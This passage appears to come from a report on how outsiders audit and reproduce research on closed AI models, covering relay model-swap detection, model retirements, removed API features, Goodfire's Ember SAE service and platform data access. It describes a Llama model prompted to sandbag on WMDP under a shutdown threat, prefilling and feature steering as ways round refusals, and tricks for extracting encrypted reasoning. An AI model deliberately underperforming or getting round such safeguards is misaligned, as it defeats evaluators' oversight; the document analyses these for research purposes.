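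3. The auditor puts the questions to the relay. If it gives k answers that don't match, the auditor works out how often a model with a disagreement rate of p₀ would give k or more. If that is less than 5% of the time, the auditor reports a mismatch.

For GPT-5.4, the auditors had 317 questions, and the official model disagreed with itself on 5 of them (1.6%). The upper limit p₀ is about 4.1%, or 13 disagreements. A relay that answered every question would fail with 20 or more disagreements (6.3%).

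Across 16 models, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same price class or a cheaper one. They had no false alarms when they checked each of the 16 official endpoints against itself, or in 28 further checks with new questions in September 2026. With only 44 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6% (at 95% confidence). An audit cost at most $0.67 at the prices they recorded, excluding the initial work of choosing the questions.

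Fang and colleagues designed their method to ignore some differences that Gao and colleagues' test detects. Relays often add their own instructions, such as telling the model to act as a customer support agent. Fang and colleagues tried six set-ups with different instructions, temperatures and retrieved documents. Their method raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the genuine model, while Gao and colleagues' test rejected 29 of the 30. These rejections are errors only for someone who wants to know which model is underneath, since the added instructions did change the text.

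A relay might also switch models for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the auditors reached a 95% detection rate when the relay sent between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of similar quality, they reached the same rate when the relay sent between 22% and 55% of requests to the substitute.

On eleven real relays, 12 of 42 endpoints failed the test. Chance can't explain this, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two failures in 42. Ten of the 12 failing endpoints claimed to serve Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. Seven relays sold Opus at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This pattern fits relays substituting other models to save money.

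Fang and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of fraud. A relay that added a search tool would give different answers without changing the model. In one of their tests, a system prompt asking for approximate answers made a genuine model fail.

The official model can also change. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints after 179 days, ten still matched their original answers. The eleventh, GLM-5, differed from its stored answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. A relay that forwarded every request to the official GLM-5 would have failed an audit based on the old answers.

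The method has two further gaps for research on internals. It uses the official API as its reference, so it can't show whether the vendor describes its own model correctly. It also passed all nine quantised versions that Fang and colleagues tried, although a more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of them from the reference. Such a version might satisfy a customer, but its activations would differ from the original's.

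### Honest causes of a mismatch

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights. A 4-bit format can store only 16 values. If these are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. The model's output text may look much the same, but its activations shift slightly. Batching several users' requests also shifts the activations.

Mistakes in serving can have larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explained why some users had been getting worse answers since August. One error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Another error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, could make the software drop the most probable next token.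 Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that its own evaluations had not caught the problems.

The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Two laboratories could therefore have got different results for weeks without either making a mistake. The compiler bug creates a different problem for researchers studying internals. It affected the choice of a token after the model had computed its probabilities, so a correct feature list for that step could have appeared next to a wrong token.

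Vendors also change their models on purpose, and outsiders can misread the result. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between its March and June 2023 versions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had switched from nearly always answering that a number was prime to nearly always answering that it wasn't. Its behaviour had changed, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

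### Retired models and studies that nobody can rerun

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing code. Kapoor and Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex and nobody would be able to reproduce their results. OpenAI then said that researchers could keep using Codex through a special access programme.

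Notice periods are longer now. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI does not always seem to follow this schedule. In October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for public models. Going by the dates in their names, the Claude models that Anthropic retired in 2026 lasted between 12 and 25 months, which isn't long compared with the time it can take to publish a paper and have someone else follow it up.

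Several models that matter to the research on internals and audits have gone or will go soon:

| Model | Use in research | Status on the vendor's own API, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic's SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Retired July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The "spider" swap and the sabotage game | Retired November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The auditing agent in *AuditBench* | Active, but the guaranteed period ended in October 2026 |
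| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests by Wang and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues | Active until at least February 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | Extracting and grading answers for Wang and colleagues | Shuts down January 2027 |

Outsiders never had access to the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but while the models were available through the API, they could check whether the behaviour that Anthropic's readings were meant to explain occurred in ordinary use. The last row shows a less obvious dependence on the API, since even someone who had saved every transcript from Wang and colleagues' study could not repeat the grading exactly after January.

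Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies when it retires them, and says it hopes to make past models available again, but it has set no date. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic kept it available to paying users and, on request, through the API. OpenAI's customers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

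Preserved weights make a later rerun possible, but only if the vendor agrees to run them. Repeating a study of features would also require the old SAE, its labels and perhaps the old serving software, none of which Anthropic mentions in its promise.

Attempts to rerun published work on closed systems seem to be rare. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) report one in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They studied the Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is and which Google retrains from time to time. When they used the then-current version to rescore the language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark, the models' ranking changed. New scores were not comparable with old ones because the API had changed.

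The same could happen with a feature tool if the vendor retrained the SAE. Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the effect because they had the texts to score again. A researcher who had saved only feature names would not have the activations needed to measure it.

### Functions that vendors have restricted or removed

A vendor can keep a model available while withdrawing the functions that researchers used to study it. Mason and Anand write that early APIs returned log-probabilities, but that current frontier and reasoning models typically return only text. The limits that Mason and Anand proved for text-only supervision therefore apply fully to these models, and the entropy signal they propose as a remedy is unavailable.

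Vendors have a documented reason to be careful with log-probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) combined them with a setting that raises or lowers the probability of chosen tokens, and recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. A vendor could block this version of the attack by restricting the combined use of the two functions, and still return log-probabilities to researchers.

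**Sampling controls.** Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature, top-p or top-k. Temperature sets how strongly the model favours its most probable next tokens, and the other two exclude improbable ones. Under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected any setting except the default. Anthropic explains in general terms that it sometimes withdraws parameters that no longer apply to current models, and it recommends guiding the model with prompts instead. A prompt can change what a model writes, but it doesn't let a researcher control random sampling.

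Wang and colleagues could not repeat their temperature trials on these newer models. Fang and colleagues also set the temperature to zero for their audits, but their method may still work without that setting. It raised no false alarms in four tests through coding agents, where they could not control the temperature.

**Prefilled replies.** Older documentation from Anthropic shows how a user could write the start of Claude's reply, such as "Hello, my name is", and have the model continue. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, says in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support this. A user's complaint on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes the resulting error message. Neither source gives Anthropic's reason. Prefilling can help attackers,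 because a model is more likely to comply with a harmful request if its reply already begins with agreement.

It was also one of the best tools in *AuditBench* when a helper model wrote the prompts. Outside auditors can still use the technique on open-weight models, but not on current Claude models through the public API.

OpenAI stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. The company's notice gives no reason. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in AL2, their middle level of access. Outsiders who need to fine-tune OpenAI's models will soon have to arrange it with the company.

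Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is being deceptive or suspects a test. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned this reasoning in full, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting now returns the raw version. A different model writes the summary, and recent Claude models omit it unless the user asks for it. On several of these models, a user who asks Claude to include its internal reasoning in the reply may get a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

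The summary has the same problem as a feature label, because another model selects what to keep. The summariser might drop a hesitation or a passing remark about being in a test as unimportant. If the summary contains no such remark, a researcher can't tell whether Claude never made one or the summariser left it out.

Anthropic's stated reason is misuse, particularly distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output without permission. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API sends an encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning with each reply, and the user returns the copy on the next turn so that Claude can take it into account. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic argues that a model trained on such material could gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

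To prevent this, the API now rejects a request if the system prompt, tools or messages before an encrypted block have changed. The rule applies to everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic accepts that some people have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, so it lets them delete the affected reasoning and continue.

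Deleting the reasoning defeats the purpose of some experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one earlier message influenced Claude's decision. The obvious test is to change that message, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. If the reasoning is deleted too, the researcher has changed two things and can't tell which one affected the decision.

Account restrictions also affect replication. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it. Anthropic says that this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to move their material to new accounts. If one laboratory submits another's transcript, the API removes the reasoning and processes the request without returning an error. The model would then continue the conversation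 without seeing its own earlier reasoning, and the laboratory might attribute any difference in the results to something else.

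## The Goodfire Ember service: a research tool that was filtered, then withdrawn

When Goodfire closed its feature API, outside researchers lost the feature search, labels and steering that their studies had used. They can still check some of that work, because Goodfire had built the service on open-weight Llama models and published most of its SAEs. If the models had been closed, the researchers would have had only their own notes and saved results.

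### From a chat window to a closed API

Goodfire's September 2024 preview was a chat window for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an SAE running behind it. Ember followed on 23 December 2024 and let users' own programs read and edit features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named the online retailer Rakuten and two AI safety companies, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among the early users.

Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember on 10 January 2025 and announced them in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The SAE for the 8B model reads layer 19 and has about 91 features active at a time, while the one for the 70B model reads layer 50 and has about 121.

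By April 2025 Ember had become a broader platform for many kinds of AI model. In February 2026 Goodfire added a one-line notice to its older research posts to say that it had deprecated the SAE demo and API. The notice gives no reason. The same month Goodfire described a "model design environment" that it used for its own research and shared with customers.

Goodfire's current platform is called Silico, and the company's *Build AI models the way you write software* invites readers to request access. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, a seat costs enterprise customers $1,000 a month. The advisory firm Verdantix also lists a macOS version that individual researchers can download. But anyone repeating an Ember study on Silico would first have to rewrite the study's code.

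### What Goodfire filtered, and why

Like the preview, Ember screened inputs and outputs. Goodfire said it had removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and it still offered to consider safety researchers' requests for missing features.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in the 8B model's SAE and 3.5% in the 70B model's. These figures include dead features, which never fire. Goodfire didn't separate these from the harmful features, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 30% was harmful content. Goodfire also removed "toxic" features from the publicly downloadable 70B SAE before release, according to its model card, which repeats the offer to safety researchers.

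Goodfire had sensible reasons to filter a public service. Steering can make a model do things it was trained to refuse, and Goodfire had worked with Haize Labs to demonstrate this. A labelled feature for a dangerous behaviour would have let any customer easily control that behaviour on Goodfire's own servers. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAE had learned from its training data of a million real chatbot conversations.

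These reasons apply less to the downloadable file. Goodfire itself didn't believe that releasing SAEs for such models would meaningfully affect the risk of biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough. Anyone with the Llama weights can also train an unfiltered SAE or fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

The filter also left many features available. Outside researchers found features labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty" through the API and used them in studies. Someone studying deception therefore had much more to work with than someone studying violent crime.

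### What a missing feature can mean

This kind of filter needn't change the model's answers. The preview edited features but always added back the part of the activation that the SAE had missed. In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt (3, 1) as (2.5, 0.5), with an error of (0.5, 0.5). If the vendor deletes feature B, the SAE rebuilds (2.5, 0) and the error grows to (0.5, 1). The sum is still (3, 1), so the model's output doesn't change. Whatever B represented is still in the model, but users can no longer see or steer it.

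Researchers can therefore conclude little about the model when a search fails to find a feature. Goodfire may have removed the feature, or the SAE may never have learned it, since the training conversations included little about some subjects. The model may represent the concept at a layer other than 50. The search could also miss a feature that has an unhelpful label, because it compares the user's words only with the labels, according to Goodfire's API reference page *Accessing Features*.

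The API could also hide the removal of a feature by returning the next-best one in its place. One function compared two sets of conversations and returned the features that best distinguished them, five for each set by default. If Goodfire had removed the feature most relevant to requests for help with a crime, a researcher comparing those requests with ordinary ones would probably still have received five features for them. One might have been about detective fiction, and the researcher might have concluded that Llama treats such requests as fiction.

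With an open model, researchers can test which explanation is right. They can train a new SAE on the same layer, using text that covers the missing subject, and see whether a feature for it appears. If one does, the model represents the concept, and either the filter or the original SAE's training explains the gap. If none appears, the evidence is weaker, because even unfiltered SAEs miss some concepts.

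### Steering a model that underperforms on purpose

*Auditing games* and similar studies test whether evaluators can catch a model that is sandbagging. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small study posted online, used Ember to try to undo sandbagging. The researchers used 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama 3.3 70B got 58.6% right with an ordinary prompt, but only 15.6% with a prompt warning that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent.

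They then picked 15 features by hand. Five had to do with deception or testing, including one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". Five concerned expertise, accuracy or following instructions. The last five were meant to be irrelevant, such as pirates, glass as a building material and Japanese emoticons. The researchers steered the sandbagging model with each feature at four strengths (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1), which makes 60 settings, and measured

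recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The best setting, which turned down one of the irrelevant features, about probability word problems, recovered 26.3%. Turning down the misrepresentation feature recovered 24.7%, the second-best result, and turning up the emoticon feature recovered about 21.8%. A sentence added to the prompt, telling the model that it was not in an evaluation and needn't worry about a shutdown, recovered 83.3%.

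A recovery of 25% sounds like a quarter of the hidden knowledge, but the formula converts it into an accuracy of only 15.6 + 0.25 × 43 = 26.4%. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%:

| Setting | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, no steering | 0% | 15.6% |
| Emoticons, turned up | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Pure guessing | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| Misrepresentation, turned down | 24.7% | 26.2% |
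| Probability problems, turned down | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Added sentence in the prompt | 83.3% | 51.4% |
| No sandbagging | 100% | 58.6% |

A model can score as low as 15.6% only if it can identify some of the right answers and avoid them. If steering only disrupts the avoidance, the score will return to about 25%, the average for guessing, without revealing what the model can do. On 1,000 questions, guessing would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of tests, so even the best of the 60 settings falls within that range. A score well below chance already suggests that a model is failing on purpose, so an evaluator learns little more by steering it back up to chance.

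The strongest edits may also have damaged the model's knowledge. In one of Goodfire's demonstrations, Llama described the Andromeda galaxy while being steered to talk like a pirate. Most of its facts were still right at strength 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were wrong at 1.4, though Claude, grading the style, still gave high marks. The three best features in the sandbagging study all did well at strength 1 or −1.

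The researchers wrote that steering might only be adding "more targeted noise", and that a prompted model is a poor stand-in for one that sandbags of its own accord. A reader then asked how much a random direction at layer 50 would recover on the same questions. The study doesn't include that comparison. Its irrelevant features served some of the same purpose, and the best of them did as well as the best deception feature.

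Saved answers would allow a more direct test. If steering restores knowledge, the model should improve most on the questions it normally gets right. If steering turns avoidance into guessing, the model should score about 25% both on those questions and on the rest.

### Whether the API accepted a random direction

As documented, the Ember API gave users no way to add a random direction directly. The functions on Goodfire's reference page take text, labels, feature numbers or Goodfire's own features, not directions supplied by the user. In the published source code, an edit consisted of a feature or group of features, a number, and a mode, either "nudge", which adds to the feature's strength, or "pin", which fixes it. Conditional edits, such as turning up humour whenever the model talks about pirates, also took only features and numbers. An experimental option accepted a "controller" object,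 but Goodfire documented it only for conditional edits of features.

Other hosted tools do allow this. Neuronpedia lets users upload a list of numbers as a steering vector, and gives an example for a Gemma model.

Ember's users could still have edited randomly chosen features, because the API returned features by number. Editing many of them together, with random strengths, would have approximated a random direction. From January 2025 the released SAE files contained every remaining feature's direction, so researchers could have calculated how far each edit would push the model and matched the sizes of the edits.

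### Steering a model's claims about consciousness

A much bolder claim also depends on Ember. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own focusing, then asked about their experience. Most of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested described having an experience nearly every time. To test whether this was play-acting, they repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B and steered it through Goodfire's API.

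They reasoned that if the model was only acting, turning up features for deception and roleplay should produce more claims of experience. They changed one feature at a time, in 13 steps from −0.6 to 0.6, and asked ten times at each step, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The project's website gives the results for each feature. These are the "yes" answers out of ten at both ends of the range and without steering:

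| Goodfire's label | Turned down (−0.6) | No steering | Turned up (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 6 | 3 | 1 |
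| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 10 | 3 | 0 |

In a second test, Berg and colleagues changed two to four such features together. The model answered yes in 48 of 50 runs with the features turned down, and in 8 of 50 with them turned up. They infer that, if the results are taken at face value, the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experiences.

The effect is large, and greater agreeableness doesn't explain it. If turning the features down just made the model more agreeable, it should also have said yes after other prompts. But it reported no experience in any of 20 runs after prompts about Roman history, after prompts about consciousness as a concept, or with no preparation, whichever way the features were turned.

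The paper reports no test with unrelated features or random directions. This gap is more serious here than in the sandbagging study because the conclusion is much stronger. Random pushes would be unlikely to move the answers the same way for six unrelated features, but these six have similar meanings. Their directions may overlap, in which case the six results would count as fewer than six independent ones. Anyone with the SAE file and the features' numbers could measure the overlap.

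"Suppression" is also a misleading word for what the API did. An SAE feature's activation is never negative when the model runs normally. Goodfire's preview allowed negative values as a way of blocking a feature, and Berg and colleagues added features scaled by values as low as −0.6. If a deception feature was already inactive when the model answered, this pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction from the feature, possibly to values that normal text never produces. To test whether deception features produce the denials, the researchers would have needed to set those features to exactly zero and change nothing else.

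The feature labels may also be misleading. The label of the last feature in the table suggests that turning it up should make the model hide that it is artificial. But the model never claimed to be conscious at that setting, and with such features turned up together it gave answers like "I am a machine processing language, not experiencing." Berg and colleagues interpret these denials as the performance. But the feature may instead fire on text about an AI's artificial nature and produce more of it when turned up. The experiments on disclaimers and emotions in other models found mismatches between label and effect that were at least as large. To help decide between the two readings, researchers can use the open weights to calculate which words the feature's direction makes more likely.

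To support their findings, Berg and colleagues steered the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model gave truthful answers 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. They report no score without steering, so readers can't tell whether turning the features down made the model more truthful, turning them up made it less truthful, or both.

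They also checked whether steering just weakened the model's safety training, which discourages violent or explicit text as well as claims to be conscious. On prompts for violent, sexual and self-harm content, the average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 on a five-point scale, whichever way they turned the features. But Goodfire was screening inputs and outputs, and a filter that blocked the prompts or replies could have produced the same low scores. The description of the test doesn't mention a filter. Toxic content did get through in one condition, where it scored 2.05 with the features turned up and 1.00 with them turned down. This is evidence against the idea that turning the features down loosens safety training, though it also shows that steering had some effect on toxic content.

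Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the steering result. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) cites the paper but examines the related question of whether models report sentience, not whether these particular features control the report. Berg and colleagues promised to release their code, but any part that calls Goodfire's API will need rewriting.

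### What researchers can still rerun

| Part of the service | What survives | What is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The weights of both Llama models | Ember's serving software and settings |
| SAEs | Files for layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model | The features Goodfire removed, except by request |
| Labels | Those in papers and saved edits, plus Neuronpedia's own for the 70B model | Search through Goodfire's labels |
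| Edits | Any that users saved | New edits from Auto Steer |
| Screening | Goodfire's general description | The filters that acted on users' inputs and outputs |

A laboratory with enough hardware can do more with the surviving files than Ember allowed. It can read every remaining feature on any text, steer without a content filter and add random directions. The 70B model's weights are about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the laboratory needs several large processors or a shared research service that runs open models. In January 2026, visitors could still browse the features on Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page, but they couldn't test their own sentences because the site had not enabled inference for this SAE.

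The hardest part of a rerun may be finding the right features. Both studies identify theirs by Goodfire's labels, and the SAE's model card directs readers to Ember for labels. Neuronpedia's labels come from a different model and may be worded differently. A researcher could run sentences about deception through the SAE and see which features fire, but several might fit. Goodfire noticed that its SAEs often contain "echo" features, which respond to similar text, and that reducing a behaviour often requires editing more than one of them.

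Old files on the original researchers' computers could solve this. When an Ember user saved an edited model, the file recorded each feature's label, its number in the SAE, its highest recorded strength, the mode and the chosen value. The number should identify the feature in the public SAE file. Goodfire's preview scaled edits to the highest recorded strength, so an edit of −0.6 in Ember probably meant −0.6 times that maximum. If Berg and colleagues or the sandbagging researchers published such files, someone else could repeat their edits almost exactly and add the missing random baseline.

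Auto Steer is harder to replace. According to *Mind the Coherence Gap*, another outside study of steering Llama through Goodfire, the tool wrote examples with and without a requested behaviour, found the features that distinguished them, and optimised those features' strengths. It returned the feature numbers and strengths, so a saved result can still be applied to the open model. But nobody outside Goodfire can run the tool to get a new result or check how much its choices varied from one request to the next.

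Researchers may be able to repeat the steering experiment in Berg and colleagues' paper for longer than the simpler experiment that came before it. The first experiment needed only text, but that text came from closed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI is about to shut down.

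## Social media data access: errors, closures and the EU scheme for vetted researchers

Goodfire ran Ember for little more than a year, so there is only a short record of research done through it. Social media companies have supplied data to researchers for far longer. Outsiders have caught several errors in that data, usually by comparing it with data from outside the research tool, such as the posts that ordinary users saw.

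### A data set that left out half of Facebook's US users

Social Science One, a partnership between Facebook and academics, gave researchers figures on which web links people saw and shared on Facebook. Godinot and colleagues recall that the company repeatedly delayed this data, which was supposed to cover all US users. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found that the figures didn't match a report on widely viewed posts that Facebook had just published. Facebook then acknowledged that the researchers' data omitted about half of its US users, those who hadn't engaged with enough political pages for the company to estimate their politics. It blamed a technical error.

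An omission like this can badly distort a result without leaving a trace in the data. Suppose that 20% of the links politically engaged users open are political, against 4% for everyone else, and that the two groups are the same size and open equally many links. Overall, 12% of the links opened are political, but a researcher whose data left out the less engaged group would report 20%, and so would a second laboratory that repeated the analysis on the same file.

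Giglietto could find the error because Facebook had published a second set of figures about the same service. A company trying to deceive researchers would probably not have published those figures, so the error looks accidental. It still went unnoticed for more than a year, and Godinot and colleagues list it among errors that undermined published academic work.

### An experiment on a feed that changed

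Around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook and outside academics ran experiments on Facebook users. One experiment gave some users a chronological feed for three months, while a control group kept the usual algorithmically ranked feed. The team reported in *Science* in 2023 that users with the chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

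But the algorithm changed during the study, without notice according to Godinot and colleagues. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues explained in a 2024 comment in *Science* that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation that the control group saw.

Suppose the usual feed normally contains 8 misleading posts in every 100 and the chronological feed contains 7, so the algorithm makes things slightly worse. If emergency measures cut the usual feed's figure to 5 and leave the chronological feed alone, the algorithm appears to make things better. Running both conditions at the same time normally protects an experiment from outside events, but it doesn't help here because the event affects one feed more than the other. The experiment correctly measures the difference between the feeds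 while the emergency measures are in place, but not the algorithm's usual effect.

An outside study of steering could go wrong in the same way. If the vendor tightened a safety filter halfway through, and the filter blocked steered answers more often than ordinary ones, the researcher's results would combine the filter's effect with the effect of steering.

### Comparing research tools with users' feeds

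TikTok now offers researchers the TikTok Research API, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers them the Meta Content Library. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared the data from both tools with what a user would have seen. They set up one fake account on Instagram and one on TikTok and had software swipe through the recommended posts for more than 200 hours across the two. The software saved over 4,000 posts, along with everything the platform sent to the browser with each one. The Instagram account ran from July to November 2024, around the US election, and the TikTok account ran in January and February 2025, around the German election. Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts through the research tools between March and June 2025.

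Researchers could reportedly get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The two shortfalls have different causes, and the Instagram figure is out of date.

Instagram's shortfall comes from a rule about the size of accounts. Meta gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with a minimum number of followers, and it has lowered that minimum twice. Bekavac and Mayer applied all three versions of the rule to the posts they had saved:

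| Minimum number of followers | In force from | Saved posts that researchers could not get |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

A researcher using the library in early 2024 would have missed 49% of this account's feed, compared with 2% after the change. The original rule was plausible because small accounts usually have small audiences, but Instagram often recommends their posts to many strangers.

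On TikTok, most of the missing posts seem to have disappeared from the platform itself. By 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the saved posts were no longer online, because someone had deleted them or made them private, or for reasons TikTok didn't give. Only 53.6% of the political posts were still available, compared with 79.2% of the others. If a feed held 100 political posts and 900 others, a researcher collecting it afterwards would find about 54 and 713, so politics would appear to make up 7% of the feed instead of 10%. At each check, between a third and two-fifths of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 plays.

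One account per platform, set up to follow politics during an election, isn't enough to estimate how large these losses are for users in general. Platforms may also remove more political material at election time. But the error probably runs in the same direction elsewhere, since moderators remove posts for the same reasons that make researchers want to study them.

TikTok has a reasonable case for not serving deleted posts, because people who delete something usually want it gone. But this means that research data sets keep shrinking after collection. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever the API no longer returns. Meta sends out lists of withdrawn posts and requires researchers to certify that they have deleted them. Two teams who run the same analysis a year apart will get different results, even if neither makes a mistake.

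Some posts never reach the tools. New TikTok videos can take 48 hours to appear in the API, and posts from new accounts on Meta's platforms can take up to four days. A video that spreads quickly and is removed the next day may never appear. Bekavac and Mayer add that neither tool covers live streams or Instagram's temporary Stories, and their own software didn't collect these either.

The posts that researchers do receive come with less information than users' browsers get. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields sent to the browser, 100 in Meta's research API and 14 on its research website. For TikTok, they cite a July 2023 count of 186 fields in the web version and 32 in the API. These counts exaggerate the loss somewhat, since many of the fields probably have no research value. The names of some missing fields suggest that they record content warnings, fact-checks,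 limits on sharing or the detection of AI-generated content. Those fields would show how the platform had treated a post, but neither company documents them, so researchers can only guess what they mean.

Earlier audits of TikTok's API found public videos missing, accounts absent for no stated reason, and view counts well below those on the site. TikTok's documentation warns that the API's view counts may be up to ten days old, which explains part of the difference.

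The companies' design choices affected how easily anyone could make these comparisons. TikTok's API accepts the number in a video's web address, so the match is exact. Meta's library gives each post a new identifier to protect privacy and can't search by web address. Bekavac and Mayer therefore had to match Instagram posts in several stages, with bulk searches and then by hand where the result was ambiguous. They also needed fake accounts and automated collection, which may conflict with the platforms' terms for researchers.

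Platforms limit how much of the permitted data researchers can collect and how they can analyze it. Meta permits 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments in any seven days. The most commented post in the saved feeds had about 3.2 million comments, so collecting them all would take seven weeks. TikTok allows 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day. Researchers must analyze the data in computing environments that the company runs or approves, often with code the company has checked, and reviewers look at the results before researchers can export them. Some platforms also ask to see draft papers before publication.

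### Ads that Meta deleted before regulators could find them

The cases so far involved faults, privacy rules or decisions about scope, but in 2025 Reuters reported something closer to manipulation, based on internal documents from Meta. Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable archive of the ads on its platforms. According to Godinot and colleagues' summary of the report, Meta tracked which keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators then found few scams and held off on stricter rules, which spared Meta the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

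Every search returned a true result, because Meta had removed the ads. But the regulators had taken their searches as a sample of all the advertising in Japan, and Meta had cleaned up the sample. The proofs cover a different case, in which a provider has to change some answers and an auditor who already knows the truth can catch it. A query with a known answer would have exposed nothing here, because Meta didn't need to falsify any answer.

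A vendor that could see a safety researcher's queries could likewise tune its model to them. If someone spent a month looking at features on 200 prompts about poisons, the vendor could train the next version to behave well on similar prompts. The feature readings would be accurate, but the researcher would learn little from them about how the model handled other dangerous subjects. There is no evidence that an AI company has done this, and one that did might think of it as fixing a reported problem. The Japanese regulators' mistake was to search for predictable things through a channel the company could watch.

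### The end of free Twitter data and of CrowdTangle

Twitter, now X, ended its free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

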